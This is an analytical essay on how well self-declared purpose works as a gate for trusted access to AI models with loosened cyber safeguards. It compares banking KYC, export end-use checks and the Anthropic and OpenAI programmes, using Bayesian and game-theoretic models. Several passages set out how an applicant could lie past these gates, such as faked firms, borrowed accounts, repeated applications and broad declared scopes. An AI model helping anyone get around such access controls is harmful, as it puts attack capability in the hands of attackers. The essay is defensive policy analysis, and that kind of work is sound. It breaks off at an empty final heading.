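# How reliable is self-declared purpose as a gate for access to dangerous AI capabilities?

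## What is a declared purpose, and where does it decide who gets access?

A declared purpose is an applicant's own account of what they will do with something someone else controls, such as a machine tool, a bank account, a length of synthetic DNA, or an AI model with some of its safeguards loosened. Many such things are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, so whoever controls them often asks for this account before granting access. The gate is the decision to grant or withhold access, before or during use, and the gatekeeper is whoever makes that decision. Banks and exporters have used such gates for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models now use them too, chiefly for cybersecurity and biology.

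OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces one such AI gate, gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer could send it to fix the flaws, and a thief who has copied the code could send it to exploit them. The best answer to both is the same list of flaws and their locations. The word "my" declares ownership, but the thief can type it as easily as the engineer. Because the wording doesn't distinguish the two, the gatekeeper asks what the request is for.

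Asking users to state their purpose may not help. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them, then wipe the logs. The requests differed only in their opening lines, yet all three models refused one version and complied with the other. Since an attacker can write whatever opening lines work, the paper proposes ignoring stated intent and scoring the technical substance: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it.

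Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the content of a request in the grey zone is not enough to decide whether to answer it, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does somebody trying to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it.

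The two positions are closer than they look. Linder and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request alone, and Wybitul agrees that attackers can easily fabricate the context they supply in a chat. Wybitul proposes using context that is hard to fake, such as ID checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates. But these show who somebody is or what they are permitted to do, not what they are going to do.

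### Identity, standing and purpose

An applicant can make three separate claims. Identity is who they are. Standing is what they are entitled to do, by qualification, by their job, or by permission from the owner of whatever they mean to work on. Purpose is what they will do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards on its Claude models for approved security workers, covers all three. Applicants give a photo ID or a business registration number for identity, and describe how they will use Claude for purpose. The tier for offensive work also covers standing, through professional certifications or confirmation that each test has prior authorisation.

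A gatekeeper can check the first two claims against records that other people keep. A passport office can confirm a name, a company register a firm, and an examining body a certificate. Nobody keeps such records of intentions, and the closest substitute is evidence of purpose in the work itself, above all in its target. A penetration tester (someone whom a company pays to break into its own systems) has permission to attack particular systems, and a gatekeeper who can see which systems the tester attacks can check them against that permission. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), where it tied wider access to stronger confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. But a gatekeeper can make this check only after the work has begun, and only if it can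 watch the work.

People with real credentials can have criminal plans. In 2023 Ryan Goldberg managed incident response, the work of helping companies through a breach, at the security firm Sygnia. Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims at another firm, DigitalMint, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Between April and November of that year, according to the US Justice Department, the two men and Martin's colleague Angelo Martino deployed BlackCat ransomware against American victims. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, and the men split their share three ways. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, according to the department, and each received a four-year sentence. Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026.

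The case didn't involve an AI gate, but at the time of the attacks these men could have shown a gatekeeper genuine passports and proof of their employment and defensive work. If they had said they needed help with incident response, that would have been true of their day jobs. We can't tell from one case how common such people are, but it shows that someone with genuine proof of identity and standing can still have a criminal purpose, and that the skills that earn someone standing in this field are much the same as those an attacker needs.

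Checking identity gives investigators a name to pursue after misuse. Wybitul makes roughly this case for ID checks that cost under $2 a user, arguing that they leave an audit trail and may deter some people from trying. This benefit relies on applicants fearing consequences, so it depends on whether they expect anyone to notice and whether anyone could reach them.

### How a declaration fails

The simplest failure is a declaration the applicant knows is false, as when someone who stole code claims to own it. Because the declaration is already false when it is made, a good enough check before access is granted could in principle catch it.

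A declaration can also be true when made and become false later. A researcher might get access to test their employer's software, then fall out with the employer and use the same tool to attack the company. Or a firm might request access for its own work, then start using it for a new client. Even a thorough interview at the application stage can't catch these later changes, so the gatekeeper has to check again during use or ask for a new declaration when the work changes. Anthropic does something like the latter by treating security work for customers as a separate use that needs its own approval.

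A declaration can also stay true of the applicant while someone else uses the access. A criminal might steal an approved engineer's password, a colleague might borrow the account, or a buyer might resell the machine. Diversion means that a good or capability passes to a user or use other than the declared one. It covers both this failure and the changed purpose, and it can happen even when the applicant is entirely honest. In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic's reasons for caution included the risk that capabilities could be diverted and that access could be compelled, as when a government orders a firm to hand it over. The company also named a higher risk that capabilities are passed on or repurposed when an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

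Measures that stop other people from using an approved account do little to verify the account holder's purpose. From June 2026, OpenAI required individual members with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger, phishing-resistant account security. This helps protect an honest applicant's account from thieves, but it does not stop an applicant who lied about their purpose from using the models.

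### Four settings

Purpose questions came to banking relatively late. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard against money laundering, first drew up its recommendations in 1990. The 1996 version, *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering*, mostly required banks to check identity and standing. Banks had to identify clients from reliable documents, verify that a company existed, check that anyone acting for it had the authority to do so, and, if in doubt, find out on whose behalf a customer was really acting. They had to examine background and purpose only for large, complex or unusual transactions with no apparent economic or lawful reason, and then "as far as possible".

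FATF made the question routine in its 2003 revision, which had banks obtain information on the purpose and intended nature of each business relationship. FATF (2012), the standard now in force, kept the question and was last amended in June 2026. These checks are called know-your-customer (KYC), a name other industries have borrowed. The customer signs the declaration, and the bank's compliance staff read it. If the customer lies, the bank may close the account or report its suspicions to the authorities, and prosecution may follow. FATF's rules forbid the bank to tell the customer about a report. Much of the declaration's value is that it gives the bank something to compare later conduct with. FATF expects banks to keep checking transactions against what they know of the customer, so a man who said his account was for his wages and then receives large sums from a foreign shell company has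 contradicted his declaration.

AI developers took over the vocabulary of customer checks along with the practice. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names "strong KYC and identity verification" among the objective criteria that should decide who gets advanced capabilities. In a trusted-access programme, a developer loosens safeguards for vetted applicants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes the general idea as restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted user groups and use cases, so that both the person and the purpose matter. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was asked for a working exploit of an already published flaw. An ordinary user got a warning or a refusal, while a user with trusted access got the exploit code with instructions. The applicant or an administrator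 at their organisation signs the declaration, and the developer's reviewers and automated systems read it. The penalty the developer controls is loss of access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but an applicant it turns down may try again after seven days.

An end-use statement is a statement of who will use an exported good and for what. The buyer or the final user signs it, sometimes with a government's endorsement, and the formal version is called an end-use certificate. The exporter reads it, and so do the licensing officials who decide whether the good may leave the country. Officials may later visit to check that the user and the use are real, which is called an end-use check. A buyer who lies risks losing future licences, being put on a trade blacklist or being prosecuted. But the signer usually lives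 abroad, often in a country that will not extradite them. The exporter is within the authorities' reach and can also face penalties if it knew the statement was false or ignored plain signs that it was.

A biosafety attestation is a statement by a researcher or an institution that biological work has approval and safe oversight. The lead scientist or an officer of the university or company may sign it, often relying on a committee that has reviewed the project. It may go to a funder, a supplier of dangerous materials, a DNA seller or, more recently, an AI developer. A scientist can lose their job and an institution its research money over a false attestation, so established laboratories have much more to lose than a person who has invented one. The attestation is also mainly about official standing, and a committee can confirm that it approved a project without knowing what one member of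 the team plans to do with the results.

### Two kinds of error, and the lies nobody counts

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets in an applicant who intends harm, and a false refusal turns away one whose purpose is legitimate. Wybitul calls the same errors under-refusals and over-refusals when they occur in a single answer. With a given set of checks, a stricter gate reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of false refusals when it launched its programme, writing that earlier restrictions had created friction for good-faith work.

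False acceptance and false declaration overlap only partly. A student who claims to be a professional so that a model will stop refusing to help with their homework has made a false declaration but intends no harm. The researcher who turned on their employer after a year had declared their purpose truthfully, and the gatekeeper made no mistake at the time in letting them in. Counting lies on application forms would therefore miss some of the danger and include some harmless lies.

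False declarations are hard to count because only the detected ones enter the records. If no honest applicant is wrongly accused, the observed rate of false declarations is the true rate multiplied by the share that the gatekeeper catches. Suppose a programme with 10,000 applicants finds 100 false declarations. If it catches half of all lies, 200 applicants (2%) lied, but if it catches one in twenty, 2,000 (20%) did. The number found would also rise if the programme hired more investigators, even if people lied no more often.

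The lies that are discovered also differ from the ones that stay hidden. Clumsy liars get caught more often than careful ones, and some harms are easier to notice. Ransomware leaves a victim with locked files and a ransom note, while an answer about viral proteins may produce nothing visible for years, or ever. Detection also depends on what the gatekeeper can see. OpenAI has warned that when customers reach its models through another company's platform, it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of the request. A low count of false declarations from such a platform might mean that users were honest or only that OpenAI could not see the false declarations.

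False refusals are just as hard to count. Honest researchers who are refused access may give up or go to a competitor, and they seldom write in to prove that the refusal was a mistake. The gatekeeper therefore can't tell from its records whether it stopped an attacker or turned away an honest researcher.

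## How much can a statement that anyone can make tell a gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper can't count the lies it failed to catch, but it can work out how much a declaration would tell it under given assumptions. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds. If 10 applicants in 10,000 are malicious, the odds that any one of them is malicious are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Once the gatekeeper has seen an answer:

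odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often malicious applicants give an answer or pass a check, divided by how often honest ones do. If both groups do so equally often, the ratio is 1 and the gatekeeper learns nothing. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more reassuring the answer or passed check is.

### A worked example

Suppose 99.9% of honest applicants state a benign purpose (the others leave the box empty or type a joke), and so do 98% of malicious ones. These figures, like those in later calculations, are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.999, or about 0.98, so the odds that an applicant is malicious move from 1:999 to about 1:1,018. Questioning 10,000 people therefore barely lowers the malicious share, from 0.1% of applicants to 0.098% of those admitted.

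A gatekeeper learns more from the rare bad answers. Malicious applicants fail to state a benign purpose 2% of the time and honest ones 0.1% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by 20. But honest applicants so outnumber malicious ones that about 98% of those turned away for a bad answer are honest.

A gatekeeper could also add a check, perhaps a call to the applicant's employer. If 95% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones pass it, its likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21, so passing cuts the odds that an applicant is malicious to roughly a fifth of what they were. About 2 malicious applicants get in instead of 10, and about 500 honest applicants fail the check.

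| Illustrative figures | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9,990 | 10 | 0.100% |
| State a benign purpose | 9,980 | 9.8 | 0.098% |
| Also pass the check on one try | 9,481 | 2.0 | 0.021% |
| Also pass the check within ten independent tries | 9,980 | 8.7 | 0.088% |

With one try each, the check refuses about 64 honest applicants for every malicious one it stops. That is worthwhile only if an average attacker would do more harm than 64 wrongful refusals. The number of wrongful refusals per attacker stopped depends on how many attackers apply. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious instead of 10, it would fall to about 6. The check's likelihood ratio, which measures how well it separates the two groups, would be the same in both cases, so a gatekeeper can't tell from that ratio alone whether the check is worth using.

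Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that malicious applicants who get past one hurdle are no better than other malicious applicants at the next. This hardly matters if one hurdle is a question that nearly everybody passes, but it can matter a lot if both are real checks. If each check lets through 20% of attackers and the results are independent, 4% pass both. But if a stolen staff account is enough to pass either check, the same 20% may pass both, and adding the second check stops no more attackers.

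### Trying again

The bottom row of the table shows what happens if everyone can keep applying. An attacker with a 20% chance on each try fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. So about 89% of attackers get in within ten tries, and the check has lost most of its value. Anthropic's seven-day wait after a refusal allows roughly one application a week, so ten tries take about nine weeks.

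Retries also help honest people. Of the 500 or so whom the check wrongly refuses, all but about 25 would pass on a second try. Banning retries would keep the attackers out, but it would also shut out the roughly 475 honest people who would have passed.

The 89% is correct only if earlier refusals don't affect the chance of success on the next try. The true figure could be as low as 20% if one attacker in five has a convincing false story and the other four never will, since ten tries would then let in no more attackers than one. It could also be higher than 89% if attackers learn from each refusal which story to drop, and so become more likely to succeed with every try.

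A reviewer who remembers earlier applications can lower the attacker's chance of getting through, for example by asking why someone who claimed to be a student last week now claims to run a security firm. If the attacker's chance started at 20% and halved after each refusal, they would have about a 35% chance of getting through within ten tries. This again hurts honest people whom the check refused once, because their next application starts under suspicion. It also only works if the gatekeeper recognises the applicant. A new name and email address put the attacker back at 20%, so identity checks help here even though they reveal nothing about purpose.

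A gatekeeper that remembers past lies also needs to be firm about penalising them. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) modelled an informed adviser and a decision-maker who have conflicting interests and interact repeatedly. In the model, repetition can give the decision-maker the best result available to it, but it can't get close to that result if the two sides can renegotiate. For example, a company that has vowed never to readmit a liar may relent if the liar is a large customer with a plausible apology.

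### Cheap talk

The 98% in the example is made up, but there are good theoretical reasons to expect the real figure to be high. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't in itself leave the speaker better or worse off. Such a statement can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and is talking to an employer who doesn't. Suppose she would enjoy a demanding job only if she were able enough to do it. Then she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her.

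But suppose the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. If the employer believed everyone who claimed high ability, Sally would claim it even if her ability were low. Since everyone would make the same claim, the employer would be wrong to give it any weight. A thief who wants an AI model's help with stolen code is in the same position, since he wants the model to help whatever the truth is. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), lists this among the cases in which talk can never be informative in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

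Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a milder conflict, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only somewhat. They found that the speaker reports a range containing the truth instead of an exact value, and that messages are generally more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Suppose an honest applicant's need for access is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gatekeeper wants to grant exactly what each applicant needs, and each applicant would like 0.1 more. If the gatekeeper took exact figures at face value, everyone would add 0.1. The gatekeeper can instead ask only whether the need is above or below 0.3, and grant 0.65 to those who say above and 0.15 to those who say below. An applicant who needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. Anyone who needs less prefers the small grant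 and anyone who needs more prefers the large one, so nobody gains by lying. The more extra access applicants want, the lower the dividing line has to be. Once they want an extra 0.25 or more, no dividing line gives them all a reason to answer truthfully.

So a few broad tiers of access may sort honest people who ask for a little more than they need, but won't sort attackers, who want the top tier regardless.

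Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) proved in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* that when a listener has only two options, such as granting or refusing access, talk can be informative only if there are cases where both sides prefer granting it and cases where both prefer refusing it. If every applicant wants access, none will choose words that make refusal more likely, so the gatekeeper learns nothing from what they say.

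These results assume that people lie whenever it benefits them, but real people don't always do so. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* tested Sobel and Crawford's model in the laboratory and found that senders' messages carried more information than the theory allows. That might lower the figure for malicious applicants slightly below 100%. But reluctance to lie on a form is unlikely to stop someone already planning a crime, and the experiments didn't recruit such people.

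### Making the lie cost more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an applicant's actions can be informative where words are not. In his example, an employer can't see which applicants are worth 1 to the firm and which are worth 2. Education doesn't raise productivity, but *y* units of it cost the less productive applicants *y* and the others half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

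A less productive applicant who gets the required education, *y\**, ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 available without it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer can tell the groups apart perfectly. If *y\** is below 1, everyone gets it, and if *y\** is above 2, no one does.

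A gatekeeper could look for a requirement with the same property, such as several years of published reports on software flaws. A working researcher already has these, while an impostor would have to spend years earning them or go to some trouble to fake them. Any real requirement will turn away some honest researchers and admit some impostors, because the difficulty of meeting it varies within each group. Some honest researchers work under secrecy agreements and have published nothing, and some criminals have long publication records. This is one reason to expect pass rates like 95% for honest researchers and 20% for impostors, rather than 100% and zero.

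A signal is evidence of a quality when people who have that quality can get the signal more easily. Spence points out that a signal may work for some jobs and not others, because how hard it is to get may depend on one ability and not another. A security certificate is easier for a skilled person to get than for an unskilled one, so it's evidence of skill. But it's no harder to get for a skilled criminal, like the security workers in the BlackCat case, than for a skilled defender, so it isn't evidence of purpose.

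A requirement can also persist without helping a gatekeeper tell applicants apart. In another version of Spence's example, everyone gets the education because employers expect it, although employers learn nothing about productivity from it. An hour-long application form could end up the same way. A flat fee might even keep out the wrong people, since a ransomware gang that expects a million dollars from one victim will pay more for access than a student will.

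People can have reasons not to lie even when anyone can make the statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and an older theory in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Falsifying evidence may take work, the liar may dislike lying, or somebody may check later and impose a penalty. A gatekeeper has the most control over the checks and penalties.

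### Audits

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contracts people would write if only one side knew how an investment had turned out and an audit cost money. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on what the informed side reports, because that side would always report whatever let it pay least. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like ordinary debt, where the borrower pays a set sum and is audited only if it says it can't pay.

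The same reasoning suggests that a gatekeeper should focus its audits on the claims that earn special treatment. People have little to gain from lying to get ordinary access, but may have a lot to gain from lying to get the most permissive tier.

Townsend also showed that random audits can beat a fixed rule. If auditors examine every firm that claims poor returns, and any firm caught lying loses everything, firms prefer telling the truth by a comfortable margin. Auditors can therefore save money by checking only some of these claims, but they must check enough that lying still isn't worthwhile, since nothing deters it without audits.

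In the worked example, auditing one declaration in ten would take about 1,000 audits instead of 9,990. That might keep an applicant honest if they had a lot to lose. But an audit in this model always reveals the truth, a simplification that is reasonable for a firm's returns and much less so for an applicant's plans. A gatekeeper can check whether a project exists and whether a client gave permission, but not what an applicant intends to do next month.

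### When penalties deter

How much an applicant has to lose is the subject of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be doing something else. For someone who is indifferent to risk and would get nothing by telling the truth, this means that lying pays when:

gain from the lie > chance of being caught and punished × penalty

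If a liar stands to gain $50,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $1 million to deter them. Raising either the chance or the penalty helps. In studies Becker cites of seven serious crimes in the United States, the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. The evidence is old and concerns crimes such as burglary and car theft, but if it applies here, a gatekeeper gains more by catching more lies than by printing a sterner warning on the form.

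Anonymous applicants are unlikely to be punished, because several things have to happen first. If the gatekeeper notices half of all misuse and traces one in ten of those culprits, and the police can arrest half of those traced, the chance of punishment is 2.5%. A $1 million penalty then has an expected cost of $25,000, which is half the gain in the example. Offenders can also try to lower the chance further. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, modelled an attacker, such as a hacker or bomb builder, who may be able to turn the defender's intelligence into random noise, and found that having this ability leaves the attacker better off. A borrowed identity might have the same effect for a false applicant.

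A foreign applicant may be easy to identify but still hard to punish. If their government won't extradite them, or sent them in the first place, the main penalty for being caught in a lie is losing access. That hardly deters an attacker, who would have been refused access for telling the truth, so lying is worth trying if it has any chance of success.

A prison sentence would not deter an attacker who plans to die while releasing a pathogen, even if investigators were certain to identify them, because they don't expect to be alive to serve it. Making the sentence longer therefore doesn't change the right-hand side of the inequality. The gatekeeper has to stop this person before they get access to the capability.

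That leaves people who can be identified, have careers to lose and live where the courts can reach them. Penalties can deter them, but most of them had no plan to do harm.

### Why ask at all?

A gatekeeper could accept all of this and still have good reasons to ask. One is that some applicants are careless, not malicious. Suppose an engineer is about to test a client's systems, and the gatekeeper asks whether the client has agreed in writing. She realises that nobody asked the client. She and the gatekeeper now both prefer that she stop. This is the shared "no" that talk needs in order to be informative, according to Kamada and Siththaranjan.

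Asking people their purpose works when the question is specific enough that they learn something from it or stop to think. A checkbox that reads "I will use this lawfully" probably has neither effect. The danger from liars must also be small enough that the gatekeeper is willing to admit people who give the right answer. If a single attacker could do enough damage, the gatekeeper should refuse everyone who offers only their word, whatever they answer.

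A declaration also gives a gatekeeper something to compare with later behaviour, as it does for banks. Suppose that 10% of honest users with access to a security model probe a bank's network at some point, because banks hire testers, and that 30% of malicious users do. A probe then multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 3. But among honest users who declared that they would test only their own company's software, perhaps 0.5% would ever probe a bank. If 30% of malicious users who made the same declaration still would, a probe multiplies the odds by 60, which makes it twenty times stronger as evidence, even though the declaration was almost worthless when the user made it.

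Comparing declared purpose with actual use works only if the gatekeeper can see what users do and the declared scope is narrow. An attacker who knows about the comparison will declare the broadest scope on offer, so the gatekeeper needs to ask for more proof for broad scopes. Applicants have some reason to be accurate about the tools they need. Wolitzky describes a seller who only wants to make a sale but can still be believed about which of two products is better, because either sale is worth the same to him. His recommendation raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Likewise, an attacker who wants to break into networks has no use for a biology model, so he may name the right tools and lie only about whose network he will use them on.

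Finally, a signed declaration can create liability. Proving what somebody intended is hard, and it may be easier to prove that they knowingly signed a false statement. That depends heavily on whether the statement was already true or false when they signed it, as with "The owner of these systems has authorised me in writing". If they signed a prediction, such as "I will use this for defence", they can always say that their plans changed. The signer also has to be someone a court or an employer can reach, so liability adds little against the anonymous, foreign and suicidal attackers whom penalties already fail to deter. It has more effect on established organisations. A company whose officer has signed for its staff could be liable for what they do with the access, which gives it a reason to monitor them itself.

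## What do AI companies ask security researchers, and which answers do they check?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying AI model, sold at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only applicants Anthropic has approved can use Mythos. Approved applicants therefore get a model with the same capabilities that refuses less often.

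Anthropic's public models still review code and patch known flaws, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that their safeguards block most cyber work. When the first version of Fable came out in June 2026, it sent riskier requests to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported at the time that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Security workers presumably trigger them much more often, so honest ones have a good reason to apply for verification.

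Attackers have a good reason to seek access too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do in April. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, so an applicant who lied about their purpose wouldn't need much skill to benefit.

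Defenders have found many flaws with the same models. Anthropic's partners verified at least 129,000 between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The company thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because its survey reached only some partners. Turning away a genuine defender can leave flaws like these for an attacker to find.

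### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. All three include the Mythos models but differ in how far Anthropic loosens the safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
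| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule catches only people who state their intent. Most of the others describe acts, so Anthropic can often apply them without knowing a user's motives.

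An individual needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work to apply for Defense Access. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Claims Journal describes the tier as open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's list of what to prepare doesn't include proof of such a record. Reviewers may still look for one, since Anthropic tells applicants to make sure any links to their bug bounty profiles work (bug bounties are rewards for reporting flaws). Still, going by the published requirements, someone with a genuine ID and a plausible description of security work could get Mythos 5.2 with loosened safeguards in about two days.

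An approval may also cover more people than the application describes. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is for smaller organisations, Defense Access applies to every user automatically. A company could truthfully describe the work of its two security staff and also get access for its sales department. Larger customers can assign access to particular roles or workspaces, and in the higher tiers they can add only members of the team named in the application.

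Red Team Access requires different evidence of standing from different kinds of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one of four things: membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; a testing accreditation; authority to issue entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws; or a recent credit in that list for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or redacted document from a job. A company that tests its own systems must show that it runs a security programme, for example with an audit certificate, and that its testers are qualified or have done such work before.

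Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they're authorised to test this kind of system and list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. The request for this list is the programme's most specific question about purpose. An applicant who only wants the highest tier for its prestige may struggle to answer it, and a reviewer can judge whether the listed tasks make sense for an organisation such as a power company.

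### Which answers can Anthropic check?

These requirements depend on the applicant's honesty to different degrees. Some answers are only declared, which means the applicant states them without evidence. Others are attested, which means the applicant formally confirms that they are true, also without evidence. An applicant can also document an answer by submitting something like a test report. The strongest answers are those a reviewer can check with a third party, such as a company registry or a certification body.

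In the Defense tier, Anthropic can check an applicant's identity, but the applicant only declares their purpose. Organisations also attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and replace their API keys (the codes that let software connect to the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic has some check on these security claims, because its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings meet the requirements.

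Red Team applicants attest to more, including background checks on staff and control over the devices they use. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The teams promise to work this way, but Anthropic doesn't list the approvals among the things to submit.

Most of the evidence that Anthropic can check at this level concerns skill and reputation. Checking it probably keeps out many impostors. A criminal who invents a testing firm has to either register it and wait a year or buy an existing company, and also has to find two certified testers. But AI models are making credits in the CVE list easier to earn. If a model can find a flaw in widely used software, an impostor can report it and collect the credit.

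Testing firms redact their reports to protect clients, which may remove the name a reviewer would need to confirm the job took place. Anthropic says that links to sources it can check independently speed up a review, and that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It hasn't said how often its reviewers follow the links.

Anthropic also considers risks that don't depend on the applicant's answers. The reasons it gave in October for refusing an organisation included the legal environment the organisation operates in and a main business outside defence. A firm could be refused for either reason even if it answered every question truthfully.

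After approval, Anthropic checks purpose mainly by monitoring what people do. The programme requires customers to let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated systems flag. But an organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic then has much less to compare with the declared purpose. Only organisations with such an exemption can currently use the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of flags.

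To get the separate approval for customer work, a company must describe what customers will receive from each service and name an officer who signs off on the arrangement, so Anthropic can hold a specific person accountable. The company's staff must operate the model and review the results, and customers never prompt it. This limits what a dishonest customer can do even if no one detects the lie.

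Anthropic applied the same idea to one of its own products in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. A user can't ask the tool to write an exploit. The tool is meant for code that the customer owns, but the announcement describes no ownership check, so someone with stolen code might still get a useful list of its flaws.

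### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also allows penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception.

The tiers also differ in which models they unlock. Anthropic includes its newest Mythos model even in Defense Access. For Blue users, OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and reduces refusals only on earlier ones such as GPT-6 Sol. Red users get fewer refusals on the newest models and access to specialised cyber models. So an individual who lies to get into Blue still faces the same safeguards on OpenAI's strongest models as the general public.

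Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key for signing in. In April, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, described the identity check as a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes. OpenAI's published setup for individuals has six steps, none of which requires them to describe their work. Reviewers may ask about it, and OpenAI says it considers the intended use when deciding how much access to give.

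OpenAI has much more exact requirements for the security key, so it may know more about the key than about what its owner plans to do. When an applicant registers a key, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI must be able to verify. OpenAI doesn't accept passkeys stored on phones or two key models made by TrustKey.

Organisations fill in a form. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires identification and information about the applicant's professional use, but says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It also says that inaccurate answers may delay applicants or prevent them from joining.

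Red requires a separate approval, stronger verification and access controls, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't publish a list of acceptable evidence. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, needs another approval and must connect from internet addresses it has registered in advance. Registering addresses helps to show where requests come from, but not whose systems they target. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but it doesn't tell them in its public instructions to submit proof of permission.

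| How far the answer can be checked | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared only | Description of the work and planned use; for Specialized, the tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Intended use; right to test the target systems |
| Attested | Sign-in security; for Red Team, background checks and advance approval of tests | Sign-in security, for organisations |
| Documented | For Red Team, redacted reports or contracts | Not specified |
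| Checkable with a third party or by technical means | Photo ID or business registration; for Red Team, certificates, accreditations and credits for finding flaws | Photo ID; model of security key |

In both programmes, purpose is in the top row.

### The same request from different accounts

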